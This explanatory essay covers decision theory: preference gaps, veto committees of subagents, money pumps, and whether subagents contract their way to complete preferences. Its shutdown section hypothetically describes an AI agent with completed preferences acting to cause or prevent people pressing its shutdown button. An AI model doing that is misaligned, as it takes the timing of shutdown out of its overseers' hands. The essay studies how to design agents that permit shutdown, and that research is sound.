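# Whether committees of utility-maximizing subagents trade their way to complete preferences

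## Preferences with gaps, and committees whose members can each veto

Economists and decision theorists usually assume that an agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Together with a few other assumptions, completeness implies that the agent behaves as though it were maximizing a single quantity, its utility. Much of economics depends on that result, as do some familiar arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave.

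Real agents may have gaps in their preferences. A married couple, or a board on which every director has a veto, may agree about some choices and have no collective preference about others. Such an agent can be modeled as a committee of *subagents*. Each subagent has complete preferences and its own utility function, and the committee follows a *unanimity rule*: it makes a change only if no member objects. Such a committee might not stay as it is. If the members can bargain, they may do better by giving up some vetoes in exchange for others, and a committee that does enough of this ends up acting like a single utility maximizer.

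### Gaps, indifference and utility

X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a *preference gap* between X and Y. Preferences are complete if they have no gaps.

From the outside, a gap looks much like indifference, since in both cases the agent does not reliably choose either option. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) distinguishes them by making one option slightly better (a "sweetening") or slightly worse (a "souring"). Suppose you have no preference between two envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. You will take the first if someone adds a dollar to it and the second if someone removes a dollar from the first, so you were indifferent. Now suppose you have no preference between a career as an accountant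 and a career as a clown at particular salaries. Another dollar a year for the clown would probably not make you prefer that career. Your lack of preference survives the sweetening, so it is a gap.

Unlike equality, a preference gap is not transitive. Suppose you have no preference between accounting and clowning, and none between accounting and clowning plus a dollar. You still prefer clowning plus a dollar to clowning alone.

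A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers where the agent is indifferent. A *gamble* is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and its *expected utility* is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over gambles amount to maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is completeness, which an agent's preferences fail if they have even one gap. The others are transitivity (an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z), independence (mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged) and continuity (if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture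 of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse).

Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by seven and adding twelve changes none of its choices. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how one person's utility compares with another's, which is a problem for anyone who tries to add them up.

### John, David and the pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell use themselves as the example. They have to share one pizza, and they rate the toppings as follows:

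| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone offers the pair a few swaps, say three, each exchanging their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping. They accept a swap if both prefer the new topping. Otherwise one of them vetoes it and they keep their pizza.

John and David agree that cheese is the worst and sausage is the best. Swapping mushroom for pepperoni takes John from 2 to 3 and David from 1 to 2, so it is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. John and David disagree about anchovy. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1, and David vetoes the reverse, which would take him from 3 to 1. John also vetoes a swap from pepperoni to anchovy, and David vetoes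 the reverse. So the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of them.

This case has the same structure as the clown and the accountant. Pepperoni is the sweetened option, since the committee prefers it to mushroom but still has a gap between it and anchovy. The gaps can't be treated as ties, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern *strong incompleteness*, where the agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them.

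The same committee can rank some gambles. It prefers a gamble that gives pepperoni 60% of the time and mushroom 40% to an even chance of each, because John's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and David's from 1.5 to 1.6. The 60/40 gamble *stochastically dominates* the even one, which means that one can get it from the even one by moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The committee is still deadlocked between the even gamble and anchovy for certain, since switching from anchovy to the gamble would raise John's expected utility from 1 to 2.5 but lower David's from 3 to 1.5.

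The committee can break the deadlock by multiplying each man's utilities by a *weight* and adding the results. If John's weight is 1 and David's is w, mushroom scores 2 + w, pepperoni 3 + 2w and anchovy 1 + 3w. Anchovy comes last if w is below ½, second if w is between ½ and 2, and first if w is above 2. Pepperoni beats mushroom at every positive weight. Each of these rankings is a *completion* of the committee's preferences, meaning that it fills in the gaps so that every pair is ranked. The table alone gives no reason to choose one weight over another, because John's and David's utility scales have no common unit.

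In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) pointed out that a committee under a unanimity rule can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. Each option becomes a point in a space with one axis per member, placed so that one option is higher than another on every axis exactly when the agent prefers it. The smallest number of axes needed is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for John and David. Wentworth's rule lets a member approve a swap that leaves that member's utility unchanged, whereas the 2023 rule requires both to gain. The rules agree on swaps between toppings because no two toppings tie for either man. The construction yields utility functions that fit the agent's preferences, but it doesn't show that anything inside the agent corresponds to those functions, let alone anything that could strike a bargain.

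### Two readings of a gap

Knowing that an agent has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni doesn't tell us what it will do when someone offers to swap one for the other, and writers on the subject have used "gap" in two different senses.

In 2019, Wentworth described an agent with a preference gap between two options as preferring to keep whichever one it already holds. He distinguished this from indifference, in which the agent will switch back and forth as long as switching is free. He kept this reading in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), where a gap means that the agent will not give up either option to get the other. The reading fits a committee with vetoes well, but it doesn't determine which option an agent should pick when it holds neither and has to choose.

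On the other reading, either choice is permissible. Thornley's definition of lacking a preference fits this reading, since the agent would sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. In a comment under Wentworth's post, he proposes that a decision rule first picks out the set of acceptable options, for instance by ruling out any option if the agent strictly prefers another. Offered mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, John and David's committee would rule out mushroom and keep the other two. A tiebreaker then chooses from the remaining options, for example by picking at random or by staying with what the agent already has.

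The difference shows up over a series of offers. Suppose John and David hold pepperoni, and a trader offers anchovy for pepperoni today and mushroom for anchovy tomorrow. If they treat every gap as permission to go either way, they may accept both offers and end up with mushroom, which they both like less than pepperoni. This is a *money pump*, a sequence of offers that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences than it could have been. If they refuse to trade at every gap, the trader can never make them worse off, because they accept only swaps that suit them both.

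Now suppose they hold mushroom, and the trader offers anchovy for mushroom today and pepperoni for anchovy tomorrow. A committee that always stays put refuses the first offer, has no anchovy to trade the next day, and keeps its mushroom. A committee that treats both swaps as permissible may end up with pepperoni, which is better for both members. Taken literally, the definition of a money pump covers the committee that stayed put, since it too finished worse off than it could have. Much of the later argument between the two sides was about whether reaching a bad result by refusing trades should count against an agent as much as reaching it by accepting them.

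### How the question arose

Wentworth started with financial markets. Many writers on AI had argued that a system nobody can exploit must be maximizing some utility function, and markets looked to him like a counterexample. They are about as hard to exploit as anything we know, yet economists have found that a market does not in general have a utility function (in their terms, it has no "representative agent"). Wentworth's explanation was that the same prices can go with different distributions of wealth among the traders, and the market's response to an offer depends on that distribution. On this view, a market is a committee of traders that accepts a deal only if no trader loses by it. He concluded that wherever people model something as a utility maximizer, they could use a committee instead, and he proposed human beings as an especially good case.

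Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected in a conversation that he later wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In one example, a market consists of two people, Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. The market rejects both, the first because of Alice and the second because of Bob. But if they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off. Soares thought that sufficiently capable traders would find some way to get that gain, through side payments or an agreement made in advance. Wentworth's side of the dialogue concedes a good deal but maintains a narrower point, that the pancreas and the thalamus are not going to start making side deals. Soares accepted that many existing systems pass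 up sure gains, but he denied that highly capable ones would, and those were the ones he was worried about.

Neither man pursued it for over a year, until a prize contest, the AI Alignment Awards, revived the subject. It asked for new ideas on two problems in AI safety, one of which was how to build an AI system that lets people shut it down. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), the contest drew 118 submissions, and Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for a proposal to train agents with preference gaps. Soares, one of the judges, called the proposal "a great start" but wished it had gone much further into what follows from breaking von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

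In June 2023 Wentworth and Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth wrote that Soares had convinced him his 2019 post was wrong. They claimed that John and David can improve their prospects, by the committee's own standards, if they sign a *contract*, a binding agreement to waive certain vetoes, before any offers arrive. Two months later, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen disputed their claim that agents with gaps in their preferences play strictly dominated strategies. Petersen also coined the word *trammelling* for the way repeated choice can shrink an agent's set of permissible options until it acts as if its preferences were complete.

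### Why gaps might help with shutdown

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Complete preferences make the second requirement very hard to meet. Suppose an agent's job is to earn money, and it faces three possible futures: shutdown tomorrow with $100 earned, shutdown next year with $1,000, and shutdown next year with $1,100. A useful agent prefers the third to the second. If it is indifferent between the first and the second, it must prefer the third to the first, so it has some reason to put off tomorrow's shutdown when the third is on offer. Changing the dollar amounts doesn't solve the problem, and may give the agent a reason to seek shutdown instead. Thornley shows that an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between the early shutdown and at most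 one of the two later ones. A preference gap avoids this difficulty because it can persist when one option improves. The agent can lack a preference between tomorrow's shutdown and either of the later futures while still preferring $1,100 to $1,000, and Thornley argues that it will then not spend resources on changing when shutdown happens. He acknowledges that this last step relies on the hypothesis that an agent trained to choose at random between two options will also be unwilling, as people usually are, to spend resources to shift probability from one to the other. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since tested the training method on agents in gridworlds, which are small, simple test environments.

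The three futures are related in the same way as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, with shutdown tomorrow in the place of anchovy, so the pizza contract bears on AI safety. Wentworth points out in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that if the agent completes its preferences as John and David would, it will cause the button to be pressed in some situations and prevent it from being pressed in others, even if the overall chance of shutdown does not change. This is a problem because the people who installed the button wanted to decide for themselves when to press it.

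### Reward models as a committee

Committees also turn up in the ordinary training of AI systems. Developers often cannot write down what they want from a system, so they train a second network, a *reward model*, to score its outputs, typically using people's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then train the system's *policy*, its way of turning inputs into outputs, to score higher. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and the harder the training pushes the policy towards high scores (the *optimization pressure*), the more likely the policy is to find outputs that score well because the model is mistaken. One response is to train several reward models and use their scores together, which makes a *reward-model committee*. If the models differ only in random details of their training, a disagreement between them is a sign that some of them are wrong. If they score different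 qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a disagreement may reflect a real conflict between aims. Developers can add the scores up with fixed weights, as with John's and David's utilities above, or they can accept a change only when no model scores it below some *reference policy*, the policy against which the training rule judges improvement. The second approach gives each model something like a veto. But a reward model cannot make choices or sign contracts, so if its veto disappears, the cause must be the developers' training rule or what the policy learns under it.

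## Money pumps against a committee with vetoes

If every member has a veto, no series of swaps can leave the committee with an option it likes less than the one it started with. Suppose the committee starts with option x₀ and accepts n swaps, which take it to x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. A member with utility function u could have vetoed any of these swaps and didn't, so u(x₀) ≤ u(x₁) ≤ … ≤ u(xₙ). Every member therefore finishes at least as well off as at the start, and the committee can't prefer x₀ to xₙ unless at least one member does.

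In the textbook money pump, the victim pays to trade in a circle. The proof covers this case if "pepperoni and ten dollars" and "pepperoni and nine dollars" count as separate options. As long as the members prefer to have the extra dollar, no sequence of swaps they accept leads from pepperoni and ten dollars to pepperoni and nine.

The proof requires that the members' utilities stay the same from one offer to the next and that each member compares an offer with what the committee currently holds. Any agent has the same protection if it refuses every swap that would lower its score on any of a fixed set of utility functions, even if nothing inside it corresponds to the members.

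With gambles, the vetoes protect each subagent's expected utility. John and David would both swap mushroom for a gamble with a 90% chance of sausage and a 10% chance of cheese, since its expected utility is 3.6 for each of them. One time in ten they get cheese and end up worse off than they began, but no trader can reliably bring this about.

### Which agents behave like committees

Wentworth's 2019 result covers every agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its strict preferences. The proof uses a graph with an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. Because the graph has no cycles, the options can be listed so that every arrow points forward, by repeatedly choosing an option that no arrow from a remaining option points to and adding it to the end of the list. Each option's position on the list is its utility for one possible committee member.

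That member shares all of the agent's preferences, but also ranks pairs where the agent has a gap. To restore a gap between X and Y, add an arrow from X to Y and sort again. The new arrow can't create a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain of arrows already running from Y to X, and then the agent would have preferred X to Y. So some list puts Y above X, and by the same argument another puts X above Y. Give the committee a member for each of these lists, do the same for every other gap, and the members all agree exactly where the agent has a preference. (This treats a chain of preferences as a preference. An agent that prefers B to A and C to B, but has a gap between A and C, doesn't fit any such committee, because every member would rank C above A.)

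This method uses up to two members per gap, which is often more than necessary. It gives four members for John and David's two gaps, but the smallest number that works, called the order dimension, is two.

Committees of different sizes can have the same preferences, so an agent's preferences don't determine who would take part in bargaining. Someone who ranks anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni could join John and David without changing any of the committee's preferences. All three would agree that pepperoni beats mushroom, and John and David would still disagree about anchovy. The committee would accept and refuse the same swaps as before, but any bargain would have to satisfy a third person.

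Some preferences need large committees. Suppose there are ten toppings, and an agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all of the other's toppings and at least one more. Consider the ten pizzas with a single topping and the ten with everything except one topping. The agent has a gap between olives alone and everything but olives, so some member must rank olives alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank onions alone above everything but onions. This can't be the same member, whose ranking would then be cyclic, because everything but olives beats onions alone and everything but onions beats olives alone. Each topping therefore needs its own member, so the committee needs ten members.

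By the same argument, with two thousand pizzas of this kind, the committee would need a thousand members. This is a problem for describing real agents as committees, because the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of things in it. If order dimension grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the agent could need more subagents than its world has atoms.

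The pizza example also suggests why this might not happen in practice. The same ten members represent the agent's preferences over all 1,024 pizzas possible with ten toppings, and ten is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. An agent needs at most one member per feature if it cares about a limited number of features and prefers one state to another only when some feature gets better and none gets worse. Human preferences seem to have some structure like this, though nobody has measured their order dimension.

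*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) proves that when there can be infinitely many options, no number of utility functions, even an infinite one, is enough to represent every agent's preferences. This holds even for agents whose strict preferences all agree with a single utility function.

### Committees that choose between gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealization, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) quote them in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann developed a theory of expected utility that dropped the assumption. His utility function had to respect only the preferences the agent has, so if the agent prefers X to Y, X gets the higher number. One can't recover the preferences from such a function,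 because it also gives different numbers to options with a preferential gap between them. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, or under a stronger version of one of the assumptions.

A set of utility functions can avoid the loss of information, and *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) covers such sets. The main result for gambles comes from Shapley and Baucells in 1998 and from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. Then there is a set of utility functions such that the agent likes gamble p at least as much as gamble q exactly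 when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The converse also holds. These three conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's without completeness, and they describe a committee with a unanimity rule.

The proof that McCarthy and colleagues describe is geometric. Swapping one gamble for another moves probability between outcomes, so each swap is a list of probability changes that add up to zero. Independence implies that if the agent accepts a swap, it also accepts a half-sized version, and that it accepts the sum of any two swaps it accepts separately. The acceptable swaps therefore form a cone, and continuity implies that the cone includes its surface. Any such cone can be formed by making flat cuts through its tip and keeping one side of each. Each cut corresponds to a committee member's utility function, and the side kept consists of the swaps that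 don't lower that function's expected value.

Gambles can require far more committee members than sure things do. With four outcomes, the changes from one gamble to another fill a three-dimensional space, and a cone in three dimensions can be round, like an ice-cream cone. Each member makes one flat cut, and no finite number of flat cuts produces a round cone. The agent may therefore need an infinite committee for gambles, although two members are always enough for choices between the four outcomes themselves.

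When there are infinitely many outcomes, the conditions have to be stronger. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved their result using a demanding form of continuity and asked whether a weaker one would do. McCarthy and colleagues proved that the ordinary form isn't enough, since some preferences satisfy it and independence but can't be represented by any committee of expected-utility maximizers. An agent with such preferences may have no subagents to do the bargaining, even in principle.

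### The same trades in both directions

Section 1's pizza table is enough to show both what the vetoes prevent and what they cost. These are the four offers, with each man's utility before and after:

| Offer | John | David | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy for pepperoni | 3 → 1 | 2 → 3 | John |
| Mushroom for anchovy | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | David |
| Anchovy for mushroom | 2 → 1 | 1 → 3 | John |
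| Pepperoni for anchovy | 1 → 3 | 3 → 2 | David |

The top two rows show the trades the trader offers to move the committee from pepperoni down to mushroom. John vetoes the first, and David would have vetoed the second. A committee that flipped a coin at every preference gap would accept both trades one time in four, which would leave each man a point worse off.

The bottom two rows are the route back up, which would leave each man a point better off, and John's veto closes that too. His veto makes sense. Once the pair hold anchovy, David has no reason to allow the swap to pepperoni, and John would be stuck with a topping he likes less than the one he gave up. A binding promise from David would reassure him. A single agent might need no promise, because it could treat the two swaps as one plan, as Thornley argued in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*

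Completing the committee's preferences doesn't necessarily secure the gain. Suppose the committee maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with a weight of 1 for John and less than ½ for David. Anchovy then ranks below mushroom, so if the committee judges each swap only by the topping it brings, it will still refuse the anchovy and never get the pepperoni. The loss is therefore partly due to judging swaps one at a time. *Why Not Subagents?* includes a related case in which many vegetarians are offering sausage for mushroom. Mushroom is then worth acquiring to trade, whether or not one's preferences are complete.

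The missed gain also depends on the trader accepting only anchovy for the pepperoni. In Wentworth and Lorell's game, each offer replaces whatever topping the pair have, so a committee holding mushroom can refuse the anchovy and still take the pepperoni later. It can never finish that game with a topping it likes less than one it was offered. If it accepted an offer, it could only have moved up from there. If it refused an offer, it didn't prefer that topping to the one it held, so it can't prefer it to anything it later traded up to.

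The committee can still do badly on average. Suppose that on Monday the pair start with cheese and get offers of mushroom and then anchovy. They take the mushroom, and John vetoes the anchovy. On Tuesday they start with cheese again and get offers of anchovy and then pepperoni. They take the anchovy, and David vetoes the pepperoni. Neither day's result is bad on its own. But if John had waived his veto on Monday and David his on Tuesday, they would have had anchovy on Monday and pepperoni on Tuesday, which would have raised each man's average by half a point. Wentworth and Lorell's argument for a contract depends on gains of this kind, spread over many possible sequences of offers.

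### Passing up free gains

In the dialogue that Soares wrote up, Wentworth calls a system weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also takes guaranteed gains. In the dialogue's example, a trader will give one pepper for a mushroom and two mushrooms for a pepper. An agent that refuses both offers loses nothing, but it ends up with one mushroom fewer than an agent that accepts both. The immunity proof establishes only weak efficiency. Soares agreed that getting a utility function also requires assuming strong efficiency, and admitted that he had sometimes blurred the two by talking loosely about pumping money out of a system.

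They disagreed about how often to expect strong efficiency. Wentworth thought competition explains why weak efficiency is common, since anything that others can drain of resources soon has none. He saw no equally strong pressure against passing up gains. This seems right about speed, since an agent that someone can pump may quickly lose everything, while one that passes up gains only falls behind its rivals. But if the rivals take those gains, they will end up with more of the resources, so competition should push towards strong efficiency too, though more slowly.

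Soares also gave an example in which the members can't pay each other. Alice and Bob know they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, the roles are reversed. Suppose each cares only about their own money. If they vote once the offer arrives, whoever would lose the dollar vetoes it. If they vote beforehand on whether to accept whichever offer comes, both approve, because each expects to gain $499,999.50. Changing only the timing of the vote, with the same members, utilities and unanimity rule, is worth almost a million dollars to the pair. A committee whose members can veto policies, rather than each trade, can therefore look much more like a single maximizer.

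### Keeping what one has

Before Wentworth described the veto committee's behavior, economists called it *status quo maintenance*, the tendency to keep what one has unless something clearly better comes along. People often ask for more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it, which is hard to explain if they have a single fixed ranking of objects and money.

One explanation is that owning something changes what a person prefers. The economist Michael Mandler objects in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004) that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, which makes it impossible to say whether a decision made that person better or worse off. He proposes that the person's preferences stay the same and are incomplete. In *Economics without Preferences*, he describes people as being "of several minds" about some trade-offs and denies that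 this makes them irrational. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) also connects status quo bias with incomplete preferences, which it describes as the preferences shared by every member of a family of complete ones.

The immunity proof depends on Mandler's version because it compares the committee's last option with its first using the same utility functions. If John came to prefer whatever topping was in front of him, a trader could lead him from one topping to another with his approval at every step, and we would have no fixed standard for judging whether he had gained or lost.

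### When the committee holds neither option

A rule of keeping the status quo can't settle a choice between two options when neither is the status quo. Suppose John and David have only cheese, and a waiter offers them a choice of mushroom or anchovy. Both men would accept either one in place of cheese, so the unanimity rule allows either swap without choosing between them. If each man holds out for his favorite, they keep the cheese, which both like least.

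If the waiter offers the pizzas one at a time, the order determines which one the committee ends up with. Xiaosheng Mu's *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (2019) analyzes a decision-maker who goes through a list, compares each candidate with the current choice, and keeps the current choice when the two are incomparable. A committee that follows this procedure ends up with anchovy if the waiter offers anchovy first and mushroom if he offers mushroom first. Whoever controls the order can steer the committee's choice without ever making it worse off. It is also unclear when the committee starts to have a pizza, so its refusal to swap might depend on whether the waiter has put the plate on the table.

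Wentworth answers that the preferences don't determine the choice, and that this is acceptable because the choice usually concerns something outsiders can't see. His example is a market that receives an offer of $5,000 for five Apple shares. The shares could come from any combination of the traders who hold them, and those traders could split the money in many proportions. The details of how trading works determine which traders sell and how they split the money. An outsider notices the difference only later, when the market responds differently to some other offer.

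A market's response to an offer can depend on a hidden state, the distribution of wealth among its members, as a simplified version of an example from the dialogue shows. If Alice has p peppers and m mushrooms, her utility is log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m, while Bob's utility from the same holdings is ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns the entire stock of 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade raises her utility from 6.63 to 6.74 and she accepts. If Bob owns the same stock instead, the trade lowers his utility from 6.54 to 6.37 and he refuses.

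Wentworth extends this method to any agent whose choices depend on its history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. If "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different states, the cycle disappears and a committee can represent the preferences. This can take many states. An agent that always wants a topping it hasn't tried would need one for each combination of current topping and toppings already tried, or 80 states for five toppings. The method can also explain away behavior that looks exploitable. Someone who pays to travel from New York to Boston and then pays to come back could just prefer "New York, after a round trip". Unless one settles in advance which differences count, the claim that every unexploitable agent is a committee rules out no behavior.

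The market answer is convincing for markets because a market never chooses its own distribution of wealth, but it is less convincing for pizza, since mushroom and anchovy are both visible and a waiter can offer them at once. The futures in Thornley's shutdown problem are more like the pizzas. An agent choosing between being shut down tomorrow and being shut down next year doesn't have either future yet, so it has no current option to keep unless its designers specify a default.

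## The argument that members trade their vetoes away

Nobody can money-pump a committee whose members all have vetoes, but the committee passes up gains that its members could get by cooperating. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members will therefore trade vetoes, and will have a reason to keep trading until the committee acts like a single utility maximizer. They need to show that whenever a committee's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract improves its prospects by those same preferences, and that a committee without strong incompleteness is already a utility maximizer. They describe the post as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous. Most of it holds up on small examples, though some steps need extra conditions.

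### Exchanging two vetoes

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John waives his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy and David waives his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Under this contract the pair will sometimes switch from mushroom to anchovy, which leaves John worse off, and sometimes from anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves David worse off. If the two switches happen equally often, the pair will have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both men prefer.

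But the two swaps may not happen equally often. If the pair can often swap anchovy for pepperoni but rarely mushroom for anchovy, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. As soon as the men sign, one random draw determines whether John's waiver takes effect, and another determines whether David's does. The odds are set so that anchovy comes up exactly as often as it did without a contract.

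### The contract in numbers

Suppose the pair start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 1/2 each, and then get two offers. Each offer is mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, with probability 1/3 each, and the pair swap what they have for it only if both gain.

With both vetoes in place, a pair that starts with anchovy keeps it. A pair that starts with mushroom swaps it only for pepperoni, and the chance that neither offer is pepperoni is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The final probabilities are therefore 4/18 for mushroom, 5/18 for pepperoni and 9/18 for anchovy.

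Now suppose John waives his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy. The pair finish with mushroom only if they started with it and both offers named it, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. The rest depends on David:

- If David waives his veto too, a pair that started with anchovy finishes with it 4/9 of the time and with pepperoni 5/9 of the time. A pair that started with mushroom finishes with anchovy 3/9 of the time and with pepperoni 5/9 of the time. Averaging the two starts gives 7/18 for anchovy and 10/18 for pepperoni.
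- If David keeps his veto, a pair that started with anchovy is stuck with it. A pair that started with mushroom finishes with anchovy 4/9 of the time and with pepperoni 4/9 of the time. The averages are 13/18 for anchovy and 4/18 for pepperoni.

If David's waiver takes effect with a chance of 2/3, the chance of anchovy is 2/3 × 7/18 + 1/3 × 13/18 = 9/18, the same as with no contract. In the table, every figure is in eighteenths:

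| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| Only John waives | 1 | 4 | 13 | 27 | 48 |
| Both waive | 1 | 10 | 7 | 39 | 42 |
| John waives, David waives with chance 2/3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 35 | 44 |

Compared with keeping both vetoes, the random contract moves 1/6 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each man likes pepperoni one point better than mushroom, so each gains 1/6 of a point.

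That gain is an average. One time in three, the draw leaves David with his veto, and John's expected utility is then 27/18, less than the 32/18 he had without a contract. Suppose they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, then pepperoni. Without a contract, they would have refused the anchovy and taken the pepperoni. With this draw, they take the anchovy, and David then refuses to trade it for the pepperoni. John would like to cancel the contract once he sees this draw, so the contract has to be binding.

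### Why the draw has to be random

In this example the men could have skipped the draw. If both waive their vetoes, John gains 7/18 of a point and David gains 1/18. David's gain is small because a probability of 2/18 moves from anchovy to pepperoni, which is worth one point less to him.

If David's utility for anchovy is 4 instead of 3, he still gains 3/18 from the shift out of mushroom, but losing anchovy now costs him two points each time, or 4/18 on average. He ends up 1/18 worse off than with no contract. He would break even at a utility of 3.5. His ranking of the three toppings and his vetoes don't change, so someone who knew only which swaps the committee accepts could not tell whether giving up both vetoes outright would be good for him.

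The random contract gives David 1/6 of a point in both versions, because he ends up with anchovy as often as before. It helps both men whatever their utilities are, provided that each still prefers pepperoni to mushroom. That is, the new odds stochastically dominate the old ones. We can therefore justify the contract from the committee's preferences alone, without knowing how strongly anyone feels. This matters for a single agent with gaps, because it may contain nothing whose strength of feeling we could measure.

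### Finding the odds

The general argument works for any strongly incomplete options A, B and C, which in the example are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Let p be the chance that the committee starts accepting C in exchange for A, and q the chance that it starts accepting B in exchange for C. The frequency of C increases continuously with p and decreases continuously with q.

Wentworth and Lorell first set both chances, p and q, to 1 and compare the frequency of C with its original level. If C has become less frequent, they leave p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, C is more frequent than it was originally, because the committee sometimes takes C in exchange for A and never gives it up for B. The frequency changes continuously with q, so by the intermediate value theorem, some value of q between 0 and 1 restores the original frequency exactly. If C is more frequent when both chances are 1, they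 instead leave q at 1 and lower p.

In the example above, C becomes less frequent when both men waive, since anchovy falls from 9/18 to 7/18. If the pair instead start with anchovy only a quarter of the time, C becomes more frequent, since anchovy rises from 9/36 to 13/36 when both waive. David should then always waive, and John should waive only sometimes. If John never waived, anchovy's frequency would be 4/36, so he should waive with probability 5/9, which keeps anchovy at 4/36 + 5/9 × 9/36 = 9/36. Mushroom falls from 12/36 to 7/36, pepperoni rises from 15/36 to 20/36, and each man gains 5/36.

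This works only if both swaps can happen. One of the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which one can't. John and David each refuse any swap in which they themselves die. Both would rather John were free than in prison, even if David is dead. So the pair have strongly incomplete preferences over three outcomes:

- John in prison and David dead (A)
- John free and David dead (B)
- John dead and David alive (C)

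The contract would need someone to offer a swap from the third outcome to the second, which would mean bringing John back to life.

Wentworth replied that the committee can still complete its preferences, at no gain or loss, by adding a preference for a swap that it will never be offered. The completed ranking puts John being free on top and ranks the other two outcomes equally, so it fits a utility function. But the committee accepts and refuses the same offers as before. So the claim that the committee can become a utility maximizer still holds, but in this case it predicts nothing about what the committee will do.

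Another commenter pointed out that people can trade irreversible outcomes before they happen, by treating "John dies tomorrow" as an option today. The options in Thornley's shutdown problem take that form. So even if shutdown is hard to reverse, that alone doesn't protect his proposal from the contract argument.

### Preferences without strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell show that a utility function fits a committee's preferences if they have no strong incompleteness. They start with each option in its own set. Whenever there is no preference between any option in one set and any option in another, they merge the two sets, and they continue until no more merges are possible. There are then no preferences within a set, and at least one preference between any two sets.

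Let S and T be two of these sets, and suppose the committee prefers some option y in T to some option x in S. Let x′ be another option in S. The committee has no preference between x and x′. If it also had none between y and x′, it would prefer y to x but have no preference between x′ and either of them. That is strong incompleteness, so it must have a preference between y and x′. It can't prefer x′ to y, because it would then prefer x′ to x, and there are no preferences within a set. So it prefers y to x′. Applying the same reasoning to the other options in T shows that the committee prefers every option in T to every option in S.

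The sets therefore form a single ranking, and each option's utility is the position of its set. Without strong incompleteness, "no preference" is transitive, so the committee can treat options it has no preference between as equal.

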